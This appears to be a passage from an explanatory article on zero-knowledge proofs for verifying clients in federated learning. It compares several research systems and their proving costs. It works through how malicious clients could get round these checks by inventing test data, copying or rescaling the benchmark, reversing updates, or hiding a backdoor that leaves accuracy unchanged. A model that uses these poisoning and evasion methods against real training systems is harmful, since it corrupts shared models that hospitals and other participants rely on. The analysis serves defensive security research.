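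According to the paper, about a third of the HAR clients produced a valid proof at the strictest threshold, 0.5, and nearly all did at the higher ones. These clients were honest, so a server that blacklisted every client without a valid proof would have banned about two thirds of them at 0.5.

The proofs are fast mainly because the circuit omits most of the computation. Commey and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype checks only whether the loss is below the threshold, not whether the client ran the model or calculated the loss correctly. A client with a loss of 3 can enter 0.1 and obtain a valid proof. The paper's claim that malicious clients cannot falsely report a low loss is true only of the full design. The prototype offers no more protection than an ordinary self-report, and its timings do not indicate how long the full design would take.

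Even the full design would reveal little to the server about poisoning, because its proofs, like FedAgain's reports, concern the global model and not the updates that follow.

### Veri-CS-FL and the benchmark model

In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), clients prove something about their own models. The system, Veri-CS-FL, also saves bandwidth, because only the clients with the best scores upload their models. Each round has five steps:

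1. The server trains a benchmark model on a small, clean dataset, starting from the current global model, and sends it to all clients.
2. Each client trains its own model and calculates its cosine similarity to the benchmark.
3. The client sends the server this score, a hash of its model and a proof that the model with this hash has this score.
4. The server checks the proofs, ranks the clients and asks the top $N$ to upload their models.
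5. The server hashes each uploaded model, drops any client whose hash does not match, and averages the rest.

The last step solves the binding problem, because a client can't prove the score of one model and upload another.

A proof is 128 bytes, and the hash adds another 32. Checking a proof takes milliseconds whatever the size of the model, but generating one takes longer as the number of parameters grows. The researchers measured this for only 8 to 4,096 parameters, far fewer than even the small MNIST network in ZKP-FedEval has.

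To test the ranking, the researchers trained a model with about 1,000 parameters. They gave 20 clients 3,000 images each, with four levels of random noise added, and gave the server 400 clean images. On MNIST, averaging only the four best-ranked models gave an accuracy of over 90%, better than averaging more models or choosing four at random. This shows that the score can pick out clients with noisy data. The researchers did not test any poisoning attack, and they assume in a footnote that all clients train honestly.

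A malicious client can get a perfect score without training, because it knows the benchmark and can return it as its own model, which gives a similarity of exactly 1. If all four selected clients did this, the global model would learn only from the server's 400 images. The server could recognise an exact copy by its hash, but not a copy with a few slightly altered parameters. Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, so a client that multiplies the benchmark by ten still scores 1 and could dominate the average.

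The score is also insensitive to an update's direction because it compares whole models. Suppose the global model is (3, 4) and the benchmark is (3.1, 4.1). An honest client with unusual data sends (3.2, 3.9), and an attacker reverses the benchmark's step and sends (2.9, 3.9).

| Client | Model | Similarity of the models | Similarity of the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (3.2, 3.9) | 0.9992 | 0.32 |
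| Attacker | (2.9, 3.9) | 0.99997 | −1 |

The attacker ranks above the honest client. Wang, Jin and colleagues argue that the method is fair to clients with unusual data because malicious updates typically point sideways or backwards. Comparing the updates would reveal this, but their formula compares whole models, which barely shows it because each model consists mostly of the global model it started from.

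### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if a client proves its accuracy with a complete circuit, the server must still check that the tested model is the one it averages. If the client proves the accuracy of a rounded model, the server must average that rounded model, or at least check that the uploaded one rounds to it. With secure aggregation, the server cannot compute the hash of an individual model, so the client would also have to prove that its masked update contains the committed model. Veri-CS-FL's server receives the selected models unmasked, and Lesaignoux and colleagues leave secure aggregation aside, so neither has to solve this problem.

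The test data are a more serious weakness. Suppose the client in the toy case poisons its model by setting $w$ to 14, so that the model calls almost everyone healthy. It is now right about only one of the four patients in the table, an accuracy of 25%. The client invents four other patients: three healthy, with readings of 1, 2 and 3, and one ill, with a reading of 15. It commits to them and produces a valid proof of 100% accuracy, since all the equations hold.

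The client can do the same with any model by making up inputs and using the model's own answers as the labels. It may not even need to invent anything if it has four real healthy patients with low readings, because the poisoned model gets all of them right too.

A backdoor can pass even if the test data are perfect. Suppose the client leaves $w$ at 5 but adds an exception, so that the model classifies any patient with a reading of 13 as healthy. None of the four patients in the table has that reading, so the accuracy is still 75%. Including a few triggers in the test data would hardly help. If 2 of 1,000 test images contained the trigger, the backdoor would lower the accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is well within the standard error of almost 1 point for an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 images.

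A client could instead prove that it ran a prescribed check for backdoors. *ZORRO* (2025) does this for split learning, in which the client and the server each train part of the same model. The proof prevents the client from falsifying the risk scores that the check produces. The protection is only as good as the check, and Lesaignoux and colleagues point out that modern attackers optimise their updates to pass common defences.

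For this reason, their own system reveals as little as possible about the filtering. Its public proofs show that the server removed outliers correctly, but not which updates it rejected or how many. In Veri-CS-FL, by contrast, an attacker receives the benchmark in advance and learns each round whether its score was high enough.

### Committing to data before training

To counter invented test data, the server can make clients commit to their data before they train. A client then cannot leave out the examples that its model gets wrong. But the server cannot see the committed data, so a client that flips labels can commit to the flipped labels and still prove a high accuracy on them.

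Neither ZKP-FedEval nor Veri-CS-FL includes such a commitment. Some proofs of training do, and with them the client shows that it obtained its model by training on the committed data. This would rule out an update like C's −4.0, unless some data would really have led to it, but the proofs take a long time to compute. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares published proving times. One such system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds for each training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. A client that takes 250 steps per round would need about 61 hours to prove one round.

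### Data signed by a certified device

A source other than the client can authenticate the data. In *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (Lee, Heiss and colleagues, 2024), certified sensors, such as medical devices, sign each batch of measurements. The client then proves that it trained on exactly these measurements and that a registered device signed them, without revealing the measurements.

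Lee and colleagues built and tested the system with data from wearable sensors, using a very small network that takes nine inputs and recognises six activities. Generating a proof took 43 seconds for a batch of 10 examples and 155 seconds for a batch of 40. Checking the signatures accounted for only 6 to 9 seconds of this, and most of the rest went into proving the training. At the rate for batches of 40, proving one pass through 2,500 examples would take about 2.7 hours.

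The system proves that training was done correctly but does not prove accuracy, although devices could sign a test set in the same way. It also shifts trust to the authority that certifies the devices, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this authority could issue certificates for faulty or non-existent devices. Even an honest authority cannot guarantee that a sensor was attached to the right patient, and a label such as a diagnosis usually comes from a doctor rather than a device.

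A client could also train only on the signed batches that suit it. Lee and colleagues suggest that devices add a counter to each batch before signing it, to stop clients from resubmitting old updates. The same counter could reveal missing batches if the client had to account for all of them.

### Test data chosen by the server

If the server supplies the test data, the client can't invent them or leave out difficult examples. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning*. The organisation that sets the training task, called the publisher, keeps the test data secret while each client trains its model and sends the publisher a commitment to it. The publisher sends the test images and labels only after receiving the commitment, so the client can't adapt the committed model to them. The client then tests the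 model and proves how many answers were correct, and the other clients check the proof.

The proof covers the whole calculation, unlike ZKP-FedEval's prototype. Fu and colleagues used a small image network for CIFAR-10 and one with about 100,000 parameters for MNIST. On a laptop, each proof took 168 to 198 seconds to generate, and the network of clients took 5 to 7 seconds to verify it. The publisher also took about 200 seconds to generate the keys, which it did once at the start.

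In the system built by Fu and colleagues, the client with the highest proven accuracy combines the models for that round. In their experiment, a third of the clients were malicious and claimed false accuracies to get this role, so that they could replace the global model with random numbers. The global model's accuracy did not suffer. The experiment shows that proofs can stop clients from exaggerating their accuracy, but it did not include clients that submit poisoned models whose accuracy really is high.

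The protection also depends on fresh test data. The protocol describes a single test set, which clients know after the first round. A malicious client could then train on the test images to raise its score in later rounds, so the publisher would need new images every round. An honest hospital with unusual patients may also score badly on the publisher's images, and the proof would only confirm that low score.

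If the server has test data and can see the clients' models, it can measure their accuracy itself with far less computation than proofs require. Proofs are therefore worth considering mainly when clients want to hide their models from whoever supplies the test data. In Fu and colleagues' system, the publisher does not normally see the models, but the client that combines them does.

Liang, Guo and colleagues use the same order for language models. A company commits to its model, an auditor then chooses the test texts, and the company proves the model's loss on them. They warn that the proof supports only one stated property on the chosen texts and is not a broader guarantee of the model's safety or origin.

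### Costs for larger models

Proofs have become practical for much larger models than those in the federated experiments, at least on powerful hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times for GPT-2, an early language model, on 32 processor threads. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the output of a model with 32 billion parameters on a single graphics processor.

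| Source | Model | Text length | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 s |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama-2-7B | not given | 388 s |
| Liang, Guo and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 131 s |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |

The figures are not directly comparable because the researchers used different hardware and proved different things. Liang, Guo and colleagues added up measurements and estimates for separate operations, using synthetic numbers as inputs, rather than timing a complete proof. Solberg's proof is not zero-knowledge, and he estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the parameters of a secret model. He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that does hide the parameters. It proved about 111 tokens per second for Llama 4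 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

Measuring accuracy requires many test examples, and a client has to repeat the proof in every round. Proofs for 100 texts of 512 tokens, at 131 seconds each, would take about 3.6 hours per round. A hospital with its own graphics processors might accept this, but a phone could not do it.

*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a check that requires much less computation. The party that runs the model commits to all intermediate results and then opens only those along one path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the verification took 12.4. This checks only part of the calculation. It also reveals some of the model's parameters, which makes it less suitable for clients that want to keep their models private.

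Most of this work is meant for customers who want to know whether a company ran the model it advertised. The customer writes the prompt, so they know the input is genuine. In federated learning, a client that tests its model on its own private data supplies both the input and the answer, and a faster proof does not make that input more trustworthy.
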